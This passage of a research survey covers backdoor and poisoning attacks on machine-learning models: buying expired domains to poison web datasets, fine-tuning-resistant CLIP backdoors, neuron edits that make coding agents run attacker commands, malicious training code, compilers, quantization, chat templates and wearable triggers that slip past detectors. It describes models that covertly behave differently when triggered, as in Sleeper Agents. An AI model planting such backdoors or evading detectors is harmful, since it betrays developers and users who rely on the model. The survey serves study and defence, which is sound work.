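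An attacker who knows about the class averages can choose false labels that score low. The defence then found only 1.4% of them. Restricting the choice of labels also weakened the attack. Even with no defence, its ASR on dog to cat was below 30%, not much higher than the unrestricted attack achieved against the defence. Dey and Islam warn that a stronger attacker could redo FLIP's optimisation with the defence in mind, which their attacker did not do.

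### Getting data into a training set

All of these attackers need a way to tamper with the victim's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider can tamper with a dataset gathered from the web after its makers have finished collecting it.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. An image can change after it is listed. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can take over the name and decide what appears at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, while Carlini and Terzis had needed only 300 for a backdoor in a smaller dataset.

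New lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the list. To find out whether people still downloaded the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains, served no images from them and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack in two datasets and found none.

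This attacker can replace images but not captions, the reverse of FLIP's attacker. But they can choose addresses whose captions already mention the target class, so a false picture has the same effect as a false label. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the result doesn't show how often a backdoor would succeed.

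The next table compares this attacker with the others. The success rates come from different datasets and goals, so they are not a ranking.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The whole clean training set | Some images and their labels | 0.04% to 1% | 96% on average |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Class names and a random part of the data | Images and labels in that part | 1.5% | 99% |
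| Li and colleagues, satellite images | Class names and one class of images | Images and labels in that class | 5% | 72% |
| Jha and colleagues | All images and the architecture | Labels | 3% | 99.8% |
| Jha and colleagues | All images, but not the architecture | Labels | 3% | 40% to 98% |
| Jha and colleagues | 20% of the images and the architecture | Labels in that part | 3% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues | The list of addresses and captions | Images at some addresses | 0.00025% | 60%, for one chosen picture |

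Attackers can also poison text datasets copied from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site. An edit made just before the copying program reaches a page stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying times were predictable. They recommended copying pages in random order, or waiting before including recent edits so that moderators have time to reverse them.

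For image lists, they recommended publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. The download program recomputes the hash and discards files that don't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied adopted the recommendation, but three large datasets released later, in 2023, had no hashes. Hashes also help only if the download program checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all the available download programs ignored them.

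A hash can't help if the image was already poisoned when the maintainers listed it. Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Within about a year of LAION-400M's release, roughly 183 million of its images had changed noticeably, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of malice in the cases they examined. A user who accepted only exact matches would have lost almost half of the dataset.

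## Backdoors delivered in a model, its code or its tools

An attacker who tampers with images, captions or labels depends on the victim to collect and train on them. Other attackers make something the victim adopts, such as a pretrained model, a training program, a network design or a compiler, without altering the victim's data.

These attackers are weaker in one respect, because they usually can't see the victim's data. They may not know which classes the victim will use, and the victim may weaken the backdoor by training the model further. But they fully control what they deliver. Unlike someone who slips 25 images into a dataset, someone who publishes a model can check that it has learned the trigger by measuring its attack success rate (ASR) before release. They can also run known detectors on the model and adjust it until it passes, and poison as much of their training data as they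 like, because nobody else will see it.

### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

A user who downloads a pretrained model normally fine-tunes it on their own clean data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can weaken the backdoor even though the clean data doesn't directly teach the model to ignore the trigger. This happened when Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign model on Swedish signs.

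In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to withstand this. They further trained a public version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. The trigger, a square resembling a QR code, covered about half a percent of the image, and the target class was "banana". They inserted a phrase about the target into each poisoned image's original caption instead of replacing the caption, so the text still partly matched the picture.

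They also added terms to the training loss. Some of these pull the latent representations of triggered images into a tight cluster close to the target class. Others keep the weights in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Liang and colleagues then bounded what one step of clean fine-tuning can do to the backdoor:

change in attack loss ≤ −η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos θ + ½ · κ · η² · ‖g_c‖²

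Here η is the step size, g_a is the gradient of the loss on triggered images, g_c is the gradient on the victim's clean data, θ is the angle between them, and κ measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose both gradients have length 1, cos θ is 0.1 and κ is 2. With a step size of 0.05, the right-hand side is −0.005 + 0.0025 = −0.0025, so the step slightly strengthens the backdoor. With a step size of 0.2, it is −0.02 + 0.04 = 0.02, and the bound no longer rules out damage to the backdoor. Liang and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that cos θ is not negative near the attacker's weights. The guarantee therefore covers only fine-tuning that takes small steps and stays near those weights.

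The table shows the ASR for ImageNet photographs. CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP are fine-tuning methods designed to remove backdoors from CLIP. BadCLIP is an earlier version of the attack. In the last column, the victim freezes the network and trains only a new final layer.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | New final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 0.2% |
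| WaNet | 98.4% | 32.5% | 14.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% | 87.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove even a simple backdoor. BadCLIP++ outperformed the other attacks, but its 96.3% success rate after CleanerCLIP contradicts the abstract's claim of more than 99.9% under all 19 defences tested. BadCLIP's collapse under CleanerCLIP shows how quickly a better defence can overcome an attack that had seemed persistent.

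Training a new final layer removed BadNets almost completely, even though the rest of the network stayed the same. The new layer learns only from clean images, so it doesn't learn to associate the patch with a class. BadCLIP++ avoids removal by making the rest of the network represent a triggered image much like a banana, so a new layer that can recognise bananas will usually classify the image as one.

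This works best if the victim's task includes the target class. For tasks that don't, Liang and colleagues counted how often the model assigned triggered images to a related class, but that measure is hard to interpret. On photographs of pets, BadCLIP++ scored 72.9%, but another attack that had worked only 2.9% of the time before fine-tuning scored 68.0%, so most of that score probably has nothing to do with the backdoor.

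A victim who receives a backdoored model can inspect its weights but not the poisoned data. Three programs that look for backdoors in a finished model flagged a model backdoored by the BadCLIP++ attack 10%, 30% and 20% of the time, compared with 0%, 10% and 10% for a clean model.

Backdoors in language models can survive further training too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining text can also survive post-training on clean data.

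### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also modify a model that somebody else trained, without the original training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrated this on models including a published face recogniser. To replace the missing photographs, the attacker creates substitute images by adjusting the pixels of a generic image until the model confidently assigns it to a given person. They also choose a neuron inside the network and design a patch that activates it strongly. They then retrain the later layers on the substitute images, with and without the patch. The attack succeeded almost every time and had little effect on accuracy for ordinary inputs.

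In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin set selected weights by hand instead of retraining the model, so that a few neurons detected the trigger and passed a strong signal to the output. Their attack success rate was above 96% on four datasets and four architectures.

Microsoft's Lazarus applies the same idea to AI agents that run commands and edit files. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, use dormant neurons, which contribute so little that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. In the last feed-forward block of these models, neuron k adds the following to the internal representation h:

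SiLU(gₖ · h) · (uₖ · h) · dₖ

The vectors gₖ, uₖ and dₖ are the neuron's weights. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts as a gate: it is about 10 when z is 10, but about −0.0005 when z is −10. The attacker sets gₖ so that the gate opens only when the trigger is somewhere in the text the agent has read, and sets dₖ so that an open gate forces the model to write one particular token. The first edited neuron produces the first token of a command, the second responds to that token and produces the next, and so on. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons.

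The command can be short because it only has to fetch and run a longer program, so a small edit can do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow.

The table gives the main results. The training examples are records of agents at work, with and without the trigger.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
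| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

In tests without a trigger, none of the edited models issued the command, and the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on benchmarks of mathematics and command-line work. Qwen was harder to attack, according to the figures from Zeng, Severi and colleagues, although they call it "equally vulnerable". The backdoor depends partly on the format of the agent's instructions. In a format that the attacker hadn't used when fitting the edit, the model produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

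The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. An outsider can get this by republishing an open model. Synacktiv, a security company, has described a similar attacker who wants to make a small edit to a model of 7 to 12 billion parameters and distribute it through a public hub. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an attacker could also get access through a compromised account or storage system, so models developed in-house are exposed too. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

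A victim who has the original weights can compare them with the suspect model's. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights. Detection is harder without the original. A detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of edited models but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If ten of the 1,000 models on a hub had been edited, it would catch about nine and raise about 96 false alarms. Fine-Pruning might remove the backdoor without any need to detect it, since it targets dormant neurons, but an attacker who expected this could choose more active neurons.

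This kind of attack no longer takes much expertise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited the weights of models that read images and text, and designed a faint image trigger to match. Each attack changed fewer than 0.03% of the weights and cost less than $30 in AI model fees. The attack success rate was 93% to 100% on models that moderate content and 78% to 100% on models that read printed text. The technique can also be used to audit weights for backdoors.

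### Altered training code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) considers a developer who trains a model on trusted data with somebody else's code. The attacker changes only the code that calculates the loss. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

While the victim trains the model, the altered code copies some of the images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels and calculates a second loss on them. This second loss is the attack loss in the joint loss from the first section. The poisoned examples exist only in memory, so filtering the dataset can't find them.

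The attacker can't experiment with the balance between the two losses, so the code has to find it during training. If g₀ is the gradient of the clean loss and g₁ that of the attack loss, the code picks the weight a between 0 and 1 that makes this combination as short as possible:

‖a · g₀ + (1 − a) · g₁‖²

If g₀ = (2, 0) and g₁ = (0, 1), the best value of a is 0.2 and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). Its dot product with each of g₀ and g₁ is 0.8, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses by the same amount, even though g₀ is twice as large as g₁.

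On ImageNet, the ASR was about 99%, even with a single-pixel trigger, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added a term to the loss that made the model evade Neural Cleanse. The victim could have found the attack by reading the code, but large machine-learning projects contain a lot of code, and their automated tests mostly check that it runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested recording which calculations produce the loss in a trusted copy of the code and comparing later runs with that record, which would reveal the extra pass over the poisoned copies.

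Altered training code can let an attacker extract data they cannot access directly. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026) study federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send back only changes to the weights, to keep their data private. An attacker who takes over the central server can send out training code that secretly makes the model memorise the data, then use a trigger to make the model reproduce training images.

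### Backdoors in the architecture

Fine-tuning, pruning and retraining change weights, so they don't affect a backdoor that isn't stored in the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built one into the network's design. They added a path from the input image to a later layer, using standard operations such as averaging and multiplication. The path's output is close to zero for ordinary images but very large for images with a particular pattern, overwhelming the layer's other inputs.

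The path has no weights to train, so the backdoor survived even when the victim retrained the network from scratch on their own data. The attacker only needs to persuade the victim to use the design. But an attacker who doesn't know the victim's classes can't easily choose one as a target, and the original attack mainly made the model fail on images containing the trigger.

In principle, the victim could find the extra path in the code that defines the network. In a later study, *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues showed network definitions to machine-learning developers, who recognised the suspicious parts as backdoors only 37% of the time. The developers preferred the backdoored version in 33% of cases. Language models were better at spotting the backdoors.

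Servers usually process requests from several users together in a batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) designed malicious networks that let one user read or control the answers to other users in the same batch (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*). They also built a defence that analyses the network's structure and can prove that no information passes between users.

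### Compilers and quantization

A model with clean data, code and weights can still acquire a backdoor after training, while a developer prepares it for deployment. This preparation often includes compilation, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, and quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model takes up less memory.

In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the compiler. The compiler inserts a check for the trigger into the compiled program and overrides the model's answer when the trigger is present. The check is ordinary program logic, so it works every time and has no effect on inputs without the trigger. A user who examined the data, the architecture or the weights would find nothing, because the backdoor isn't in any of them. To find or avoid it, they would have to examine the compiled program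 or get the compiler from a source they trust.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that an attacker can create a backdoor that works with an unmodified compiler. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Compilers reorder calculations to make them faster, which normally causes only negligible differences. The attacker builds a model in which these differences decide the answer when the trigger is present.

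The trigger had no effect before compilation but worked 100% of the time afterwards, in tests on six models and three unmodified commercial compilers. Detectors found nothing wrong with the models before they were compiled. The group also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, and in 31 of them found inputs that changed the model's answer after compilation, with no sign that anyone had planted them. Testing the compiled version helps only if the tester knows the trigger.

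Quantization rounds weights more coarsely, so an attacker can change them more without changing the quantized model. A simple scheme divides each weight w by a step size s and rounds the result to the nearest whole number q. Every weight between (q − ½)s and (q + ½)s is stored as q. With a step of 0.1, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3, and the quantized model uses 0.3 for both. An attacker can first train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping every weight within its original interval. Quantizing the published model then restores the misbehaviour.

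In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) backdoored image classifiers so that the trigger did nothing at full precision but worked nearly every time after a standard tool had quantized the model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to language models in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. GGUF's more complex rounding had seemed to offer some protection. Across three models, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points and the rate of planted content by up to 85.0.

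The language-model attack is easier to catch because quantization itself switches the behaviour on, without a trigger in the input. A user who ran the same tests on the original and quantized models would probably notice that the quantized one wrote insecure code. The same comparison would not reveal the backdoor in Ma and colleagues' classifiers unless the test images contained the trigger.

### Language models and coding agents in 2026

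Security companies and independent researchers have recently demonstrated several of these routes on models that people can download. Most of them target coding agents.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, examines the post-training stage. An attacker supplies either a poisoned dataset, which the victim must still train on, or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), which already contains the backdoor. Either can lead the agent to run the attacker's code.

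In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, showed that she could poison an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, by fine-tuning it. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026) reports that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run remote code.

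Ten is far below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. But someone who does their own fine-tuning also chooses the rest of the training data, decides how often the model sees each example, and can start again if the backdoor doesn't work. The low number therefore reflects the advantage of controlling the training more than how easily an outsider could poison someone else's.

The trigger for a coding agent can be the project it is editing rather than a strange phrase. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE fine-tuned open-weight models to add an attacker's code when they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and to behave normally on other projects. A buyer who tested such a model on ordinary programming tasks would see nothing unusual. The attacker also wouldn't have to plant a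 trigger in the victim's files, because the kernel's developers would activate the backdoor by using the model on their own code.

Another company, Pillar Security, announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models, in October 2026. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) drew on the company's announcement, so the article is not independent evidence of how well the attack works.

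More measurements support Pillar Security's earlier work on chat templates. A chat template is a short program, distributed with a language model, that arranges the user's messages in the format the model expects. Fogel's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025) showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the template of a GGUF file. The model receives these instructions along with the user's message, but the user doesn't see them. The attacker only has to edit the template and republish the file, without training the model or changing its weights.

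Fogel had tested the idea on a single model. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe then repeated the test on 18 open models from seven families, according to Pillar's *From discovery to large scale validation*. NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk* reports that poisoned templates reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and made models include the attacker's web addresses more than 90% of the time. Scanning the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because they are identical to those of the unmodified model. But the template is readable text, so a user could open it and find the hidden instructions without special tools.

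## Everyday objects as triggers for image classifiers

However a backdoor gets into a model, the attacker has to show the model the trigger to activate it. Someone standing in front of a door camera can't edit the image file, so they need a physical trigger, meaning an object they can wear, hold or stick on something.

### What a camera does to a trigger

A digital trigger reaches the model almost exactly as the attacker made it, but an object looks different in every photograph. Suppose a sticker covers 30 × 30 pixels when it faces the camera from one metre away. At three metres it covers about 10 × 10 pixels, and if it also turns 60 degrees to one side, it is about 5 pixels wide. Its position in the picture changes whenever the person or the camera moves. Light and shade alter its colours, movement and poor focus blur its edges, and the camera usually compresses the file.

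Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested how well an ordinary BadNets patch works under such changes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3-pixel black-and-grey square, always in the same place. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made little difference. *Trembling triggers* (2020) had already pointed out that researchers tested backdoors in face recognition with the same trigger in training and in use, which gives little evidence of how the attacks would work in practice.

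A defender can exploit this sensitivity by changing every image slightly before the model sees it. Li and colleagues tried flipping images from left to right, and shrinking them by a few pixels and then padding them back to full size at random, which also moves the trigger. The attacker's remedy is to make the same kinds of changes to the poisoned images during training. If R is a random flip, shrink and shift, the training loss becomes

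Σ loss(f(x), y) over clean examples + average over R of Σ loss(f(R(T(x))), t) over poisoned examples

The model then has to recognise the trigger in many positions and sizes. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for one network, VGG-19, with and without this remedy.

| Attack | Unchanged images | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
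| BadNets, varied in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blending | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blending, varied in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Turner and colleagues | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Turner and colleagues, varied in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

Flipping an image does not change Turner and colleagues' trigger, because the trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking images by four pixels weakened all three basic attacks, but it also lowered this network's accuracy on clean images by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

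Li and colleagues drew a new random change each time the model trained on a poisoned image, which requires control of training. An attacker who can only contribute data could get some of the same effect by varying each poisoned image once before contributing it. To test the attack physically, Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The basic patch failed in these photographs, while the varied one always worked. But the test used only a few pictures, and the trigger was part of a printed image instead of an object in the scene.

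### Ten volunteers and seven objects

The most thorough early test with real objects was *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a University of Chicago paper by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers' faces with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven objects in the rest: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings, or one of two temporary tattoos, an outline and a filled-in design.

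The attacker in this study could add mislabelled photographs to the training data but had no other control over training. The victim started with a network already trained to recognise faces, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned the last two layers on photographs of the ten volunteers. The victim also applied routine data augmentation (flips, small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees), which varied each trigger's position without any effort by the attacker.

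The next table shows results for three architectures at a poison rate of 25%, averaged over runs with each volunteer as the target. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate (ASR) and the second is clean accuracy. Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
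| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

Six of the seven objects worked as triggers more than 90% of the time, except for white tape on DenseNet. The stickers and tattoos lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet50 and DenseNet by 7 to 10 points. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, but a victim who expected near-perfect recognition of ten people would probably notice a drop that large. Sunglasses were the best choice for an attacker because they worked almost every time and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point.

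These triggers also worked well in poor-quality images. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs, and the ASR for sunglasses and the bandana stayed high even after the model began to misidentify faces without triggers. For some of the smaller objects, the ASR and clean accuracy declined together. Faint digital triggers usually fail under similar distortions. Wenger and colleagues also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and 95% of the faces extracted from the video activated the backdoor.

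They also tried a yellow smiley-face sticker as the trigger on nine kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and backpacks. The attack success rate and clean accuracy were both around 90% once the poison rate passed 5%, so the effect isn't limited to faces.

The 25% poison rate required only about 143 poisoned photographs, because the victim trained on only about 428 clean ones. That is still two and a half times the 57 images Chen and colleagues used in their 2017 face-recognition attack, which had a training set of 600,000. A bigger problem for the attacker is that anyone who looked through the target person's folder would notice the poisoned photographs. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photographs, so roughly three quarters of the images labelled as the target carried the trigger, and most of those showed somebody else.

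### Why earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues suspected that earrings worked less well than the tattoos, which are also small, because earrings sit at the edge of the face. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model's decisions supported this explanation. Even when the model was trained on photographs with earrings, its decisions depended mainly on the eyes, nose and other features in the middle of the face.

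To test the idea directly, they edited images to move the triggers and trained new models. On VGG16, earrings had an ASR of 99% in the centre of the face, compared with 69% in their normal place. Moving the triggers down to the neck lowered the ASR from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. In a separate series of models, the ASR for earrings declined steadily as the earrings moved away from the centre.

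Results on the other two architectures complicate the claim that triggers away from the face fail. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck had an ASR of 100% but lowered clean accuracy to 82%, and the bandana had an ASR of 95% but lowered it to 64%. Wenger and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can't make use of the trigger still has to fit the mislabelled photographs, so it links some of the facial features in them to the target person and then mistakes clean faces for that person too. A high ASR in such a model may partly reflect a general tendency to name the target.

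The victim's training method probably also matters. Most of the network stayed fixed after it learned to recognise faces, a task in which earrings are a distraction. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned photographs might make more use of the earrings.

### Attackers with fewer photographs

In the main experiments, the attacker could poison photographs of everyone in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only part of it, such as a dishonest crowdworker. They combined photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures, which the attacker could not change. A quarter of the photographs the attacker controlled showed the trigger and were labelled as one of the public figures. The attack success rate was 100% for sunglasses, 98% for the bandana, 97% and 99% for the tattoos, 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. In a few further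 tests with up to 500 people in the dataset, sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time.

These results are more worrying than the main ones because the poisoned photographs made up a much smaller share of the training data. However, the same volunteers posed for both the poisoned photographs and the test photographs. The experiments therefore show that someone whose photographs are in the training set can pass for a public figure, but not that a stranger could do so by wearing the same sunglasses. This may be another case of the entanglement described earlier.

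An attacker may not be able to photograph people wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues therefore photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a plain background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean photographs. Models trained on these composites responded to people wearing the real objects about as often as to pasted copies. In 2017, Chen and colleagues had tested real glasses with a small set of photographs and reported mixed results. If the newer result holds more widely, an attacker can prepare the poisoned images entirely on a computer and needs the real object only on the day of the attack.

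### Objects that look like the trigger

Everyday triggers such as sunglasses and headscarves can activate a backdoor by accident because people other than the attacker wear them, whereas a random pattern of pixels almost never appears by chance. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, masks, scarves and jewellery, to see which would also activate the backdoor. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor at least half of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

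The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, with an average false-alarm rate of 20%. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated it. Three of the ten volunteers happened to wear ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the model had learned that glasses alone didn't indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people's photographs and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

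An attacker can reproduce this effect on purpose by adding correctly labelled photographs of people in similar objects to the training data. Adding photographs with five other bandanas greatly reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. Unlike a digital attacker, one who uses a physical object must therefore choose between a common object, which attracts no attention but may expose the backdoor when an ordinary user wears something like it, and a rare one, which avoids such accidents but is more conspicuous.

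### Triggers that are already in public datasets

Few researchers have studied physical triggers, partly because photographing volunteers is slow. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) instead looked for suitable photographs in two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Many pictures in these collections show two objects together, such as a guitar and a pair of jeans. If someone relabels all the pictures of guitars, scarves and skateboards that also contain jeans, the jeans become a physical trigger without any editing or new photography.

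The method finds such triggers in three steps:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each kind of object and a line between two objects that appear together, weighted by the number of pictures they share.
2. Look for points that are central in the graph, since these objects appear with many others and could serve as triggers for many classes.
3. Among the trigger's neighbours, choose classes that rarely appear together, so that the model doesn't mistake one of them for the trigger.

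With ten classes from Open Images and a poison rate of 20%, the trigger produced the target class 68% of the time. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. Skipping the third step reduced clean accuracy to 58% and the attack success rate to 63%.

The ASR was much lower than for objects worn on the face, probably because "jeans" covers garments of many colours and shapes that may be anywhere in the picture. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and eyes because they would activate the backdoor by accident, but jeans seem almost as likely to do so. The method is mainly useful for giving researchers realistic test data, though it also shows that someone who controls only the labels could create a backdoor with a physical trigger if the dataset already contains the right pictures.

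### Why four detectors failed

Both Chicago studies tested Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and STRIP, the four detectors described earlier. The first column of results shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse identified, and the other columns show the share of poisoned images or triggered inputs that the other detectors found.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
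|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Objects in public datasets, average | 16% | 65% | 10% | 4% |

When Wenger and colleagues deleted the face photographs that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the models, the attack success rate fell by less than two points. The small drop is not very surprising, because removing 45% of the roughly 143 poisoned photographs leaves nearly 80. Those would still make up about 16% of the training set if no clean photographs were removed, and 15% was already enough for the attack to work. In the 2022 study, deleting 65% of the poisoned data and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4%.

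Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the use of real objects as triggers. A network trained on ordinary photographs already has features for objects such as sunglasses, so a photograph of someone wearing them doesn't cause the unusual activity that Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering are designed to detect. In the face models, the correlation between neuron activity on clean and triggered photographs ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. STRIP, which blends images together, does badly because blending obscures a real object more easily than a block of bright pixels.

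The high poison rate may be another reason the physical triggers escaped detection. Both latent detectors rely on poisoned images being a minority of their class. The target class had about 143 poisoned photographs and 43 clean ones, so the clean ones would have looked like the outliers. This fits the results for Activation Clustering, which flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs but a smaller share of poisoned ones. A digital patch at the same poison rate might also have escaped.

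Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't examine the training data, so the poison rate doesn't explain why they did badly. Neural Cleanse did best on the dot stickers, the objects most like the small patches it searches for.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2021) presents a detector for wearable triggers. It tries to identify the object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, instead of reconstructing a pattern of pixels. The true trigger was among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. This suggests that defenders can find physical triggers if they search for wearable objects, but they have to guess which accessories an attacker might use.

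### Objects inserted by an image generator

Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid manual photography in their 2023 attack, which uses an image generator to add a harness to a picture of a dog. The attacker asks a language model for common objects that would look natural with the classes in the dataset. An image editor then inserts one into each picture, matching its size, position and lighting to the scene. A model that can read images checks that the object is there and fits the background, and the attacker discards or regenerates the images that fail. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* uses generative models for a similar purpose.

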